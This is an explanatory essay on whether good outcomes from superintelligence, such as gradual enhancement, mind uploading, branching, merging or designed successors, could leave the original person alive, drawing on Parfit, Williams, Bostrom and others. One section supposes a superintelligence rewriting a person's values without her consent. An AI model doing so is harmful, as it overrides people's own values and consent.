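# Good outcomes from superintelligence that a person would not survive

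## The outcomes in question and what survival means

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers who expect such systems often expect them to bring new ways of changing people, such as longer lives, enlarged minds, minds copied onto computers, and perhaps several minds joined into one. Some of the results might be very good but leave nobody the original person could call herself. Whether anyone has reason to want such an outcome is partly a question about ethics and partly one about personal identity, meaning what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. The answers already have some practical use because, as Chalmers (2014) observes in *Mind Uploading*, anyone who arranges to have their brain frozen after death has to leave instructions about what to do with it.

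Consider a schoolteacher of seventy who accepts an offer from a superintelligence. The system first repairs her failing memory. A few years later she asks for quicker thought, then for an ear for music, then for relief from a grief that has lasted half her life. Each change is small, leaves her recognisably the person of the month before, and pleases her. The changes go on for six hundred years. By the end, the resulting being remembers no classroom and no pupil, pursues aims that the teacher could not have understood, and has neither her shyness nor her temper. It enjoys its life very much. Nobody ever killed the teacher, and there was no day on which her friends could have held a funeral. ("Resulting being" is a neutral name for whoever exists after a transformation. It leaves open whether that is the original person.)

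### Four questions

Asking whether things turned out well for the teacher combines several questions. One is whether she survives, meaning whether she and the resulting being are the same individual. Another is whether the process has kept what matters in survival, which is whatever gives a person reason for special concern about some future being, the kind that makes her dread its pain and save for its old age. The answers to these two questions may differ. Most people would say that a man in the last stage of dementia is still the man who fell ill, though he may have lost nearly everything he hoped to keep by living on. Philosophers who follow Derek Parfit think the reverse is also possible, so that what matters in survival can continue even if the person does not survive.

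The other two questions are about value. Prudential value is how good something is for a particular person. The outcome may be excellent for the resulting being but bad for the teacher, if she gave up forty more years as herself so that a stranger could exist. Impersonal value is how good an outcome is regardless of who exists in it. A world of flourishing minds could be better in this sense than a world of struggling ones, even if no one from the second world survived into the first.

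All four questions assume that the resulting being is conscious. Chalmers describes two camps on whether a computer could be conscious. Biological theorists think that only living tissue can support experience, while functionalists think that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. He leans towards the functionalists, but admits that nobody knows how a brain or a computer could produce experience. If the biological theorists are right, a mind copied onto a computer is not conscious, and the question of who it is does not arise. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, grants for the sake of argument that the technology works and produces a conscious person.

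### Identity, connectedness and continuity

Numerical identity means being one and the same individual, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two new copies of a paperback are exactly alike but are two books, while a lent copy that comes back with a broken spine is still the same book. Chalmers makes the same point about people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Either could die while the other lived, so the twin's survival would not be Chalmers's survival. Survival in the ordinary sense is the continued existence of numerically the same person. Some philosophers use the word more loosely, for a relation that one person could bear to two later people at once, and mixing up the two uses causes a lot of confusion.

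Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions, character and values. If a man decides at night to ring his sister, and rings her the next morning because of that decision, his intention links him directly to the man who went to bed. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually fades over time. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, and it can join two times that have few direct links or none. A woman of ninety may have forgotten her first day at school, but she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being thirty, and at thirty she remembered that day.

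The schoolteacher's history is the same chain extended over six centuries. Its continuity never breaks, but no connectedness remains between its beginning and its end. Someone who thinks continuity is enough for survival will say that she is alive. But if her reason to care about the future was the prospect of remembering, finishing and loving particular things, very little of that remains.

Reductionism is the view that a person's identity over time consists only in physical or psychological continuities. Nations are the standard comparison, and Weir uses the example of England before and after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Once a historian knows what happened to the population, territory, culture and political order, whether it was "really" the same nation is only a choice about how to use the phrase. Reductionists think the same is true of persons, so the question of whether the teacher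 is still alive may have no answer beyond a full description of what changed and when. They disagree about which continuities count. Those who favour biological ones think the teacher lives as long as her brain or organism does, whatever happens to her character. On their view, she would not survive its replacement by a machine, however faithfully the machine preserved her mind.

On the further-fact view, identity is an all-or-nothing fact beyond those continuities, such as the presence of a soul. To someone facing an operation, it seems that either he will wake up in pain tomorrow or he will not, with no partial result. Weir gives the example of a patient who will have half his brain replaced with silicon circuits. The patient wants to know whether the person who wakes up will be *him*, and being told that it depends on how one uses words would not satisfy him. Joseph Butler in the eighteenth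 century and Richard Swinburne in the twentieth defended this view and accepted that it requires an indivisible soul. Others posit a bare fact of identity without a soul. Either way, as Weir notes, the view sets no limit in principle on what a person could live through. But nobody can check whether a person has survived. The teacher may have lived through all six hundred years, or someone else may have taken her place in the second century without any sign that she or her friends could have noticed.

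### Six kinds of case

The teacher undergoes a *gradual transformation*. Her consent is complicated, because the woman of seventy who agreed to the first improvements never approved the final result, and the being who agreed to the last ones was not much like her. In another version, the material of the brain also changes, as tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and take over their work one at a time. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive this process.

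*Scan-and-copy uploading* happens in one step. In the form that Chalmers thinks may arrive first, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes. Only an emulation is a serious candidate for keeping a person's memories and values. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

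Philosophers call it *branching* when two or more resulting beings are each continuous with one person. It happens if the scan spares the original brain, or if someone runs the file twice. Weir compares a person whose mind is uploaded to one computer with a person whose mind is uploaded to two. The two uploads cannot both be numerically identical with the original, since they would then be identical with each other, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose biological body survives the scan. The biological Dave will naturally regard Dave's house and friends as his own, but the digital Dave remembers acquiring them just as vividly.

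If a married couple *merge* their minds into one, the resulting being cannot be identical to both of them, because they were two people. But it might keep most of what each of them remembers and loves, combined with about as much from the other, so they would lose only their separateness, if they lose anything.

With *replacement by a designed successor*, by contrast, all sides agree that the original person is gone. The successor takes the place of a person or of humanity, and inherits only what its makers chose to build in. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) imagines someone painlessly killing the entire human population and replacing it with six billion new people who are very similar but not identical. He thinks we should strongly resist this on moral grounds because it would mean the involuntary death of six billion people, which the newcomers' similarity does not make acceptable.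 He objects to the killing and the lack of consent, so his argument does not obviously apply to a generation that freely decides to have no children and leaves the world to its machines.

In *imposed rewriting*, a superintelligence or whoever controls it changes what a person cares about without asking her. She keeps her body, her brain and most of her memories, and on most views of identity she survives. She may also be content afterwards, since the rewriting can make her approve of it. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of how someone could survive and still lose a great deal that she had reason to protect.

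The table sets out what each kind of case typically keeps. "Uniqueness" means that exactly one resulting being continues exactly one original.

| Kind of case | Body | Brain | Memories | Values | Uniqueness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual transformation | At first; perhaps not in the end | At first; perhaps not in the end | Most at each step; perhaps none over centuries | Most at each step; perhaps none over centuries | Yes | Yes, step by step |
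| Scan-and-copy uploading (original destroyed) | No | No | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Yes, if there is only one copy | Possible beforehand |
| Branching | In one branch at most | In one branch at most, unless surgeons divide it | Yes, in every branch at the split | Yes at the split; they may diverge later | No | Possible beforehand |
| Merging of several minds | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Yes, mixed with other people's | In part | No | Only if every party agrees |
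| Designed successor | No | No | No, except as records | Only what the makers build in | No, a new individual | Possible from those who give way |
| Imposed rewriting of values | Yes | Yes, altered | Mostly | No | Yes | No |

These six kinds can combine. A company that copies a customer's mind, runs a thousand instances of the copy and adjusts each one to enjoy its work has brought about three of the kinds at once.

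### What is technically real

Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the best-known claim to have uploaded an animal does not stand up. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" for it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The model is based on a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, with about 140,000 cells. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), says that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing and that the engineers chose by hand how signals from the brain should move the body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, adds that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the measured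 map, while every neuron has the same assumed firing threshold. The Carboncopies Foundation, which campaigns for rigorous testing in the field, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming are routines in the body model, which the brain model only switches on. It also asked whether the model carries the memories or synaptic weights of an individual fly, which is the right test for questions of identity and one that a model of a generic fly does not pass. Work on humans is much further back. The summary site for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Researchers have built "digital twins" of the brains of 6,986 people, but according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging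 and dementia with environmental conditions*, these are models of 90 regions each, fitted to scans, and not copies of anyone's thoughts or memories.

Superintelligence is relevant because much of the difficulty of mapping a brain is labour, and machines already do some of it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, because of faster microscopes and AI software that traces the cells. A 2023 estimate for the mouse brain put human proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a path to the whole mouse map for $100 million in about five years, and to a human brain running on a computer within the next few decades. These forecasts come from people close to the field and do not assume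 superintelligent help. Chalmers hopes for more from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. He thinks a superintelligence might rebuild a dead person from brain scans, video recordings, letters and the testimony of friends, because the known structure of human brains would narrow down the possibilities. The diary example counts against versions of this idea that rely on few records, since a few boxes of letters fit many different minds. Weir argues that if the further-fact view is true, no amount of computing power would make it possible to work out from physical and psychological facts whether the person who wakes up is the one who went to sleep.

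### Bostrom's early statement

Bostrom discusses that uncertainty in the essay that contains the replacement case (2003, usually cited from the 2005 reprint). In it he defends transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology, and looks forward to "posthumans" with vastly greater capacities than ours. He recognises that some ways of being might be possible but not possible *for us*, because any being of that kind would be too different to be one of us. He compares this worry to an old doubt about heaven, that a soul purified of most of what it was on earth may not be the same person.

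His first answer is reassuring: education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending it, and a person can probably survive larger additions than subtractions. New capacities would therefore not easily end her existence if her memories, activities and feelings stayed intact. This applies to the teacher's first decades but not to her sixth century, when her original memories and feelings are gone.

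In his second answer, Bostrom concedes more. Preserving personal identity "is not everything", he writes, especially if we construe it narrowly. We can value things other than ourselves, and we might be satisfied if some parts or aspects of us survive and flourish, even at the cost of other parts without which we no longer count as the same person. We may not know which parts we would give up until we understand the options better, so he recommends exploring them carefully and incrementally. He also says that we may prefer future people to be posthuman simply because their lives would be more worthwhile, a reason that would hold even if none of us could become posthuman.

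Weir quotes the central passage and reads it as relying on Parfit's idea that the continuities matter even where identity fails. He complains that Bostrom makes the point in passing, as though it required giving nothing up. Much transhumanist writing, including Bostrom's, presents the posthuman future as an escape from death. The essay Weir quotes counts 150,000 people who die every day without access to the technology, and Bostrom's later "Letter from Utopia" is signed by the reader's "Possible Future Self". Weir argues that someone who gives up on personal survival can no longer offer that escape, and that many people will then lose interest. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a digital replica that was not him.

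The complaint is fair against the sales pitch, but it conflates two of Bostrom's claims. The first is that we can value things other than ourselves, which requires no theory of identity. Parents do this, and so does anyone who plants a slow-growing tree. The second, that a person might be satisfied when parts of her continue in someone else, is harder to defend, and Bostrom gives no argument for it, though Parfit had been working on one since 1971.

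## The view that what matters can continue without identity

Someone about to enter a brain scanner will want to know whether the person who comes out will be her. In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit argues that this question sometimes has no answer, and that nothing important depends on the answer even when there is one. He extended the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Part of it concerns branching, and the rest concerns what happens when the links between a person and a resulting being weaken by small steps.

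### One upload or two

Suppose a clinic copies a customer's mind accurately onto a computer and destroys her brain in the process. On a psychological theory of identity, she is now the upload. If the clinic also loads the file onto a second computer, the result is Weir's double upload, and she is neither of the two. Parfit asked in 1971, "How could a double success be a failure?" The upload on the first computer has the same memories, plans and affections either way, and the same process put them there. If its existence is as good for the customer as surviving when it is the only upload, starting a second computer elsewhere cannot make it as bad as dying.

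Anyone who thinks that an upload is never the original will reject the first step, but Parfit's own version uses brains. Most people agree that if surgeons moved his whole brain into another body, he would go with it. People have also survived the destruction of half their brain. It seems to follow that he would survive if the surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other. In Parfit's case, they move each half into a different body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit concedes that surgeons will probably never be able to do this, but he thinks the case can still show what people care about.

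If he has died, a double success has become a failure. If he is one of the two, something must make him that one, but the halves are exactly alike. The remaining option is that he is both. Parfit takes this seriously because when surgeons treating severe epilepsy cut the bridge between patients' two hemispheres, the result appeared to be two streams of consciousness in one head. He imagines an examinee who can split his mind at will to try two calculations at once, then reunite it and remember doing both. The examinee can fairly be described as one person with a divided mind, but that description fits much less well when the halves have separate bodies, live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other when they meet. It also doesn't help to say that the two together make up the original person, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown, because if they fought a duel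 and one died, it would be unclear whether this was a murder or a suicide, and how many people were left.

Parfit concludes that we should stop asking which of them he is and look at how he is related to each. In *Reasons and Persons* he calls the important relation R. It consists of psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Personal identity (PI) is then R plus uniqueness (U), the condition that nobody else stands in R to the same original:

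PI = R + U

U is only a fact about who else exists, so it doesn't change the relation between the customer and the upload on Computer 1. Parfit's crucial premise is that what matters most must depend on the intrinsic nature of that relation. If he is right, U can add only a little value, and R without U keeps most of the value of identity.

The premise needs defending because some things, such as a winning lottery ticket, lose most of their value when others share them. Parfit admits that dividing into two people would have drawbacks. Both might want to write the same book, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. But there would also be gains, since one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher. He compares a man who regards division as death to someone who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The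 only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side.

Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, agrees that identity is not what matters but denies that branching preserves what does matter. Savage collects other philosophers' reasons for wanting a single successor. Raymond Martin finds it nearly impossible to imagine oneself into two futures at once. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that planning presupposes one future self who will carry out the plan. Marya Schechtman thinks of a life as a story, which needs one protagonist, and Susan Wolf points out that two successors could not sensibly divide one person's property and obligations. Parfit's answer to the worry about planning is that before the operation he could decide that one of the resulting people will travel and the other will stay at home, and each would wake up with his part of the decision already made.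 The legal difficulties are real, but an estate with two heirs raises similar ones. These are good reasons to prefer one upload to two, but they do not show that two would be as bad as none.

An older objection is that the argument is circular. Joseph Butler held that people can remember only their own experiences, so anyone who explains identity by memory has already assumed it. Parfit answers with Sydney Shoemaker's idea of quasi-memory. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, someone had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the way memories normally do. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past. Both uploads would quasi-remember the customer's wedding, whether or not either of them is the customer. Parfit treats intentions and ambitions in the same way, so he can describe the whole of R without first settling questions of identity.

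### The combined spectrum

The other part of the case starts from an example by Bernard Williams, which Parfit turns into a series. A surgeon has a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories and traits with some of Napoleon's. No single switch seems enough to end the patient's life, and his brain goes on working throughout, so Williams concludes that he survives even when the surgeon has flipped them all. This suggests that survival does not need psychological continuity. Parfit replies with a physical series, in which surgeons replace one per cent of a man's cells with exact duplicates, then half, then 99 per cent, and finally all of them. By the same reasoning, the man survives the loss of his whole body, which suggests that survival does not need physical continuity either.

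Parfit then combines them. In each successive case, surgeons replace more of his cells, this time with different ones copied from Greta Garbo's at age thirty. Early in the series, the resulting person has a few of Garbo's memories and now enjoys acting. In the last case, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Nobody could think that he survives this, so we can no longer say that he survives in every case.

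If there is a sharp line somewhere in the series, a few cells and one memory make the difference between life and death, and no experiment could find where the line falls. Asking the person who wakes up would not help, because her belief about who she is does not settle the matter. If there is no sharp line, then in the middle of the series the question "Will I be alive?" is like the question about England after 1066. Parfit calls such questions empty, and he finds this easier to believe than a sharp line.

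A believer in souls could object that the series would not go as Parfit describes. If a soul carried the mind, the surgeons might replace many cells with little effect, until the patient's whole psychology vanished at once. Parfit accepts that we might have discovered this, but the evidence suggests that minds depend on brains and can lose their contents gradually.

Someone who dislikes vagueness could draw a line at, say, half the cells. A patient who will keep 51 per cent would then survive, and one who will keep 49 per cent would die. It would be irrational for the first to celebrate and the second to despair, since almost the same thing will happen to both. Parfit infers that identity is not what matters in these cases. The inference is sound if we keep it modest. The two ends of the combined spectrum still differ greatly, but the difference is one of degree. Similarly, drivers are right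 to care about the difference between day and night even though dusk has no exact beginning, because they care about how much light there is.

*Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives a simple version of the main worry. Someone called Q will see a white room. If it is indeterminate whether I am Q, it is indeterminate whether I see the room, but surely I either see it or I do not. Parfit feels the force of this too. He can imagine being half conscious of a pain, but not being only partly the person who is fully conscious of it. He replies by asking what the extra fact about identity could consist in if there are no souls. Objectors then have to explain that fact, but the intuition remains, and some readers will go back to souls. They still have to deal with the branching case, which does not depend on indeterminacy and which Parfit thinks is best described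 by saying that neither resulting person is him.

### What the argument leaves people to value

Parfit claims that losing one's identity through division or accurate copying is about as good as ordinary survival. He does not deny that people exist or that death is a loss. A happy successor is not enough, because R requires that the later mind get its memories and character from the earlier one. He also gives slight weight to physical continuity and physical resemblance, and says that resemblance may matter a good deal to people who are very beautiful.

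That claim implies that two prospects are roughly equally good, but not how good either is. It may mean that a kind of death people dread is no great loss, or that ordinary survival is worth less than they suppose. Parfit found the change of view consoling. *Can you be selfish without a self?*, by Moore and Gottlieb, reproduces for a Stanford course a passage in which he compares his earlier life to a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and reports that its walls disappeared. He could now describe his death as the fact that no later experiences would be linked to his present ones in certain direct ways, such as by memory. In 1971 he expected the new view to weaken the fear of distant death, but not of near death.

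Weir draws the gloomier conclusion that it makes sense to value the continuities only modestly, compared with how much most people value surviving, and to value them less as they weaken. He bases his complaint about transhumanist promises on this view.

Moore and Gottlieb separate two positions that Parfit considers. On the Moderate View, R justifies special concern for a future person in proportion to R's strength. On the Extreme View, nothing justifies it, and I have no more reason to spare myself a toothache next year than to spare a stranger one. They find the Extreme View in the Buddhist writer Shantideva. For someone deciding whether to upload, the Moderate View implies that an accurate upload is better than death, although a low estimate of R's value would make it worth less trouble and money. On the Extreme View, she has no special reason to care about the upload, and she might do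 better to spend the money on somebody else's life.

Neither the branching case nor the spectrum settles how much value remains, because both use ordinary survival as the standard of comparison. The fact that almost everyone feels strongly about surviving also proves little. Moore and Gottlieb report in *Never forget where you came from* that Parfit thought evolution would produce special concern for one's own future whether or not it was justified. This explanation does not discredit the feeling, but it means we cannot infer that the feeling is justified from how common it is. The question therefore remains open, and Parfit's argument mainly supports a ranking: whatever ordinary survival is worth, an accurate copy is worth nearly as much.

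### Lewis, Sosa and Johnston

David Lewis tried to show that identity and R always coincide. He thought of a person as a series of momentary stages, just as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and two people can likewise share their early stages. On this account, two customers walked into the clinic in the same body, and both survive the double upload. Someone who cares about R therefore cares about identity too. One drawback is that the number of people in the waiting room depends on what the technicians do later.

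In Parfit's counter-case, which Weir retells for uploads, Computer 2 breaks down soon after the copying. Person 1 lives on and Person 2 dies with the machine. If R is what matters, Person 2 had every reason to be content before the procedure, because someone on Computer 1 would remember her life and carry out her plans. If identity is what matters, she was about to die. So concern for R and concern for identity differ after all. Lewis conceded that in such a case one can rationally want only that *someone* continuous with oneself will exist, not that this person will be oneself. He also admitted that it is more or less arbitrary how much continuity makes two stages parts of one person, so his theory still faces the problem of the spectrum. The customer can truly say on his theory that she will survive, but the theory does not establish that her survival is what she should care about.

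Ernest Sosa accepts that identity may be non-branching continuity and argues that we should then value non-branching continuity. He imagines someone who loves cubes but doesn't care whether things have six sides or square faces. When she learns that a cube just is a solid with six square faces, she should start to value such solids rather than give up her love of cubes. Weir replies with the example of a collector who prizes amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he can reasonably stop prizing it.

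Which collector most people resemble depends on why they wanted to survive. Someone who wanted to survive because she took herself to be an indivisible soul is like the owner of the amethyst. But many people want to see their grandchildren grow up and have never thought about what a self is made of. They may have no false belief to correct, so Weir's answer works less well against them than he supposes. Sosa's greater difficulty is that he has to say the customer should fear the second computer being switched on as she fears death, even if the upload on Computer 1 never hears of it. She would have reason to pay a guard to keep the second computer off. If that seems absurd, non-branching continuity is not what she values.

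Mark Johnston avoids this result. He agrees that someone facing division may reasonably care about both resulting people as she cares about herself. But he thinks this is a sensible extension of self-concern to a bizarre case that may never arise, and no reason to stop caring about identity in ordinary life. Moore and Gottlieb raise the similar possibility that, if personal identity holds up across the things that really happen to people, a theory that guides us through those is good enough, whatever it implies about science fiction.

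Weir answers that transhumanists are planning the bizarre cases. Superintelligence would make this point more pressing. If it made copying a mind cheap and reliable, someone might branch whenever she had two meetings at the same time, and "the things that really happen to people" would include division. Johnston could still hold that identity matters to people who never branch, and that a case's moral character does not change when the case becomes common. But the second claim also counts against him. If it is reasonable to care about both resulting people when division is common, it was reasonable when division was rare, and something about those people must make it reasonable. The obvious candidate is R. Johnston's caution best suits a world where copying remains impossible, and the dispute has few practical consequences there.

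### Karnofsky and Ngo on copying

Some writers on the future of AI use versions of this view to guide their own choices. In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky presents his version as the same basic idea as Parfit's, though it goes further. He thinks that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about these later people for the kind of reason he cares about friends, since they share his personality and will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and created a copy elsewhere, he would regard it as teleporting. If there were many copies, he thinks he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another. If surgeons joined each half of his brain to half of someone else's, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers but less than about himself an hour from now.

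Parfit's account does not depend on the claim that people are constantly replaced. He thinks a person ordinarily does last from one day to the next, and that this consists only in R holding between that person and one future person and no other. Karnofsky offers his claim as a report of how things feel to him, and invites sceptics to try believing it for a week. He expects them to behave normally, but that would show only that people can live with the belief, not that it is true. It is also doubtful that concern for a friend explains how people feel about their own pain, since most of us do not dread a friend's operation the way we dread our own, however much we like the friend.

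He adds that he does not much mind whether his future selves exist for their own sake. Their disappearance troubles him because his projects and relationships would end. His welcome for copying is therefore more conditional than it first sounds. A perfect copy that woke up in a distant century, with his friends dead and his projects finished, would give him much less of what he wants.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more hesitant in *My attitude towards death*. He takes duplicates as strong evidence against the idea that a self is a single thread of experience, because he finds no fact of the matter about which of two identical copies would be him. He thinks the main alternative is to care about similarity, and so to identify with any successor who is psychologically close enough. He can imagine that people in a world with copying would come to care about the survival of a copy instead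 of their own. He has evolution partly in mind as the cause, so Parfit's warning also applies here, because such a change would not show that the new attitude was justified.

Similarity is a looser test than R. A stranger on another planet who happened to have all the same thoughts as Ngo would pass the similarity test, even though nothing in her mind came from his. The difference could matter if superintelligences tried to recreate dead people from their writings. Ngo does not know how much of his blog posts, tweets and background they would need to create someone he would consider a copy of himself, and he has not seen even a rough estimate.

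A puzzle about anticipation holds Ngo back. On some theories in physics, the universe contains many near-copies of each person, with more of some than of others. Ngo does not understand what it could mean to expect to "find himself" more probably as one of them than as another. Since he cannot resolve this, he would strongly prefer an upload that left his brain intact. He also wonders whether people who lose their fear of death by changing their minds about the self have corrected a factual mistake or acquired different values. If their values have changed, death could be terrible for some people and mostly acceptable for others who are otherwise much like them.

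### The six kinds of case

On Parfit's view, accurate scan-and-copy uploading preserves what matters. *The Unimportance of Identity* describes a machine that records and destroys his body on Earth while another builds an exact copy on Mars. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, and others think that anyone who pressed the button would be making a terrible mistake. Parfit thinks both descriptions fit the same facts, and that R, the relation of psychological continuity and connectedness, holds under either one. Other reductionists require R to have a reliable cause, or even its normal cause, a living brain. Parfit thinks any cause will do, so a customer whose upload succeeds loses nothing that matters, even if the clinic's uploads usually fail.

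With branching, how much a replica's survival matters to the original depends on how long ago they split. Before the scan, the customer can look forward to both resulting people. In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the original alive but fatally injured, with a few days left, while his replica on Mars has forty years. Parfit believes that the original should regard this way of dying as about as good as ordinary survival. That is plausible after a few days, since the replica lacks only what has happened to the original since the scan. It becomes less plausible as their lives diverge. In the 1971 article, continuity runs only forwards in time, so nothing the original thinks or learns after the scan reaches the replica. An original who had lived on for ten years, married and changed his mind about most things would lose all of that if he died, and his replica's survival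 would be little consolation.

Merging preserves R only in part. In Parfit's example, compatible traits survive together, so a person who likes Palladio and a person who likes Giotto become someone who likes both. Incompatible traits weaken or cancel out, so a person who always votes Labour and one who always votes Conservative become a floating voter. Parfit thinks only the very self-satisfied would regard such changes as death. People already choose treatments that alter their character, and they could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse. But his example involves two compatible people. If a thousand strangers merged, their memories might all survive, but very little of any one person's character would.

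The schoolteacher's gradual transformation resembles another case Parfit imagined, in which beings have everlasting bodies but their memories and characters slowly change. He thinks they should speak of successive selves, and use "I" only where the psychological connections are strong, rather than call themselves immortal. The being at the end of the teacher's six hundred years would then be only her "descendant self", his term for a later self joined to an earlier one by continuity. Parfit suggests that connectedness matters more in survival than continuity does. If so, the teacher has lost most of what mattered to her without ever dying.

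A designed successor does not stand in relation R to anyone. It may have read the archives of humanity, but reading about someone's childhood is not quasi-remembering it. Parfit's argument therefore gives nobody a *personal* reason to welcome such a being, and any other reason must come from the value of the successor's own life. Parfit did not argue for handing the world to machines, though some people cite him in support of it.

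Parfit's view offers the least comfort when someone's mind is rewritten without her consent. By his measure, she may have lost more than the customer whose brain the clinic destroyed, because the upload still has the customer's values and she no longer has her own. How bad this is depends on how much the rewriting removed. But R would be just as weak if she had asked for the change, so the objection that she did not consent needs some other basis.

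## The view that nothing makes up for not surviving

Suppose a tyrant is about to rewrite a woman's memories and character, and tells her that he will then torture whoever wakes up in her body. By Parfit's measure, very little of what matters to her will continue in that person, so she should dread the torture little more than she would dread a stranger's. Hardly anyone in her position could limit their fear in this way. *The Self and the Future* (Williams 1970) builds an argument on this kind of fear, and that argument is the natural starting point for the view that self-interested hope requires survival itself.

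### Fear of tomorrow's pain

Williams describes one experiment in two ways. In the first, two people, A and B, enter a machine that copies the information in each brain into the other. Afterwards the experimenter will give $100,000 to one of the people who come out and torture the other. He asks A and B beforehand to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter gives it to the person in A's body and tortures the person in B's. The person in B's body remembers making A's choice and complains that this is what he wanted to avoid. It seems natural to say that A and B have changed bodies, and that A was right to base his choice on where his memories would go.

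Williams then retells A's half of the story as a threat. A man who has A in his power says that he will torture A tomorrow, and that by then A will have forgotten the warning. The forgetting does not help, since people forget warnings and suffer anyway. A will also have forgotten everything else he now remembers, but an accident could leave him in great pain with no memory, and he would not want that either. He will have false memories of another life, as he might if he went mad and thought he was George IV. Finally, those memories will match a real person's life, because the man will copy them from that person's brain.

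Williams thinks fear is still the proper reaction at every step. The only remaining detail is that the other person will receive A's memories in exchange, and that happens to somebody else. Yet once the man adds this detail, he has described the original experiment, in which A seemed to have nothing to fear from what happened to his old body. If A is right to be afraid, he can take no comfort in the person who ends up with his memories and $100,000. Williams remarks that the thought of the money would only make A jealous.

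The fear of torture depends on the principle, which is hard to fault, that a person can be in pain tomorrow whatever state his mind is in, as long as he is conscious. Most prospects depend more on what his mind will be like. Someone terrified of heights need not dread a mountain top if he will have lost the phobia by the time he gets there. Much of what a superintelligence might offer also depends on the person's state of mind, since six hundred years of mathematics is a fine prospect only for someone who will still enjoy mathematics. So Williams's argument, if it works, makes survival necessary for selfish hope but not sufficient. Williams himself says that A also has the loss of his own character to dread, and that many people find contented madness appalling even though the madman would not mind it.

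A reductionist will reply that at some point A's survival becomes a borderline matter, like the survival of England after 1066. Williams thinks this answer may satisfy an onlooker but is no use to A. If A knows that one of five people, including him, will get hurt, he can be half afraid and half hopeful, because it will either be him or not. In a borderline case, nothing will ever settle whether it is him. If he imagines feeling the pain, he assumes that it will be his, and if he decides that he can't imagine feeling it, he seems to assume that it won't be. Mixed feelings might suit a treasured object that has changed in some peculiar way, but there is no pain that is half his for A to expect. Williams objects even more strongly to settling the matter by convention. Lawyers have to award a much-altered piece of property to somebody, but a decision about whom to call "A" gives A no reason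 to stop being afraid.

Parfit's combined spectrum answers anyone who thinks that A would survive every possible change. Williams did not claim to have proved that A goes where his body goes. As Ninan (2021) observes in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, Williams held that his thought experiment supports psychological continuity when we imagine it from outside and bodily continuity when we imagine it from A's point of view. He ended up unsure which choice would be wise, and found that disturbing. He also asked whether the threat gets its force unfairly from the word "you", and could find no step at which A should stop following the threat. But people can follow almost anything put to them in the second person, including a clinic's promise that "you" will wake up inside the computer. The argument does show that fear and selfish hope require a yes or no answer about survival. Relation R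 comes in degrees, so someone who trusts those feelings needs a different account of what a person is.

### Soul, animal or brain

On the further-fact view, a person always either survives or doesn't, but nobody can check which. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that a believer in souls would need some justification for thinking that her enhanced brain would keep her soul. Weir allows that the soul might move to the replica when a clinic destroys a brain, but he sees no reason to expect it.

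Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism and survives as long as that organism is alive, whatever happens to its memories, so a doctor could check whether someone has survived. The philosopher Eric Olson defends this view in *To be human is to be animal*. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he examines the assumption that technology could move a person from an organism to a computer, and compares it to belief in the resurrection of the dead. Even if there are people in a next world, that doesn't explain how someone whose body has rotted could get there. Similarly, there might be conscious people in computers even though no human being could become one.

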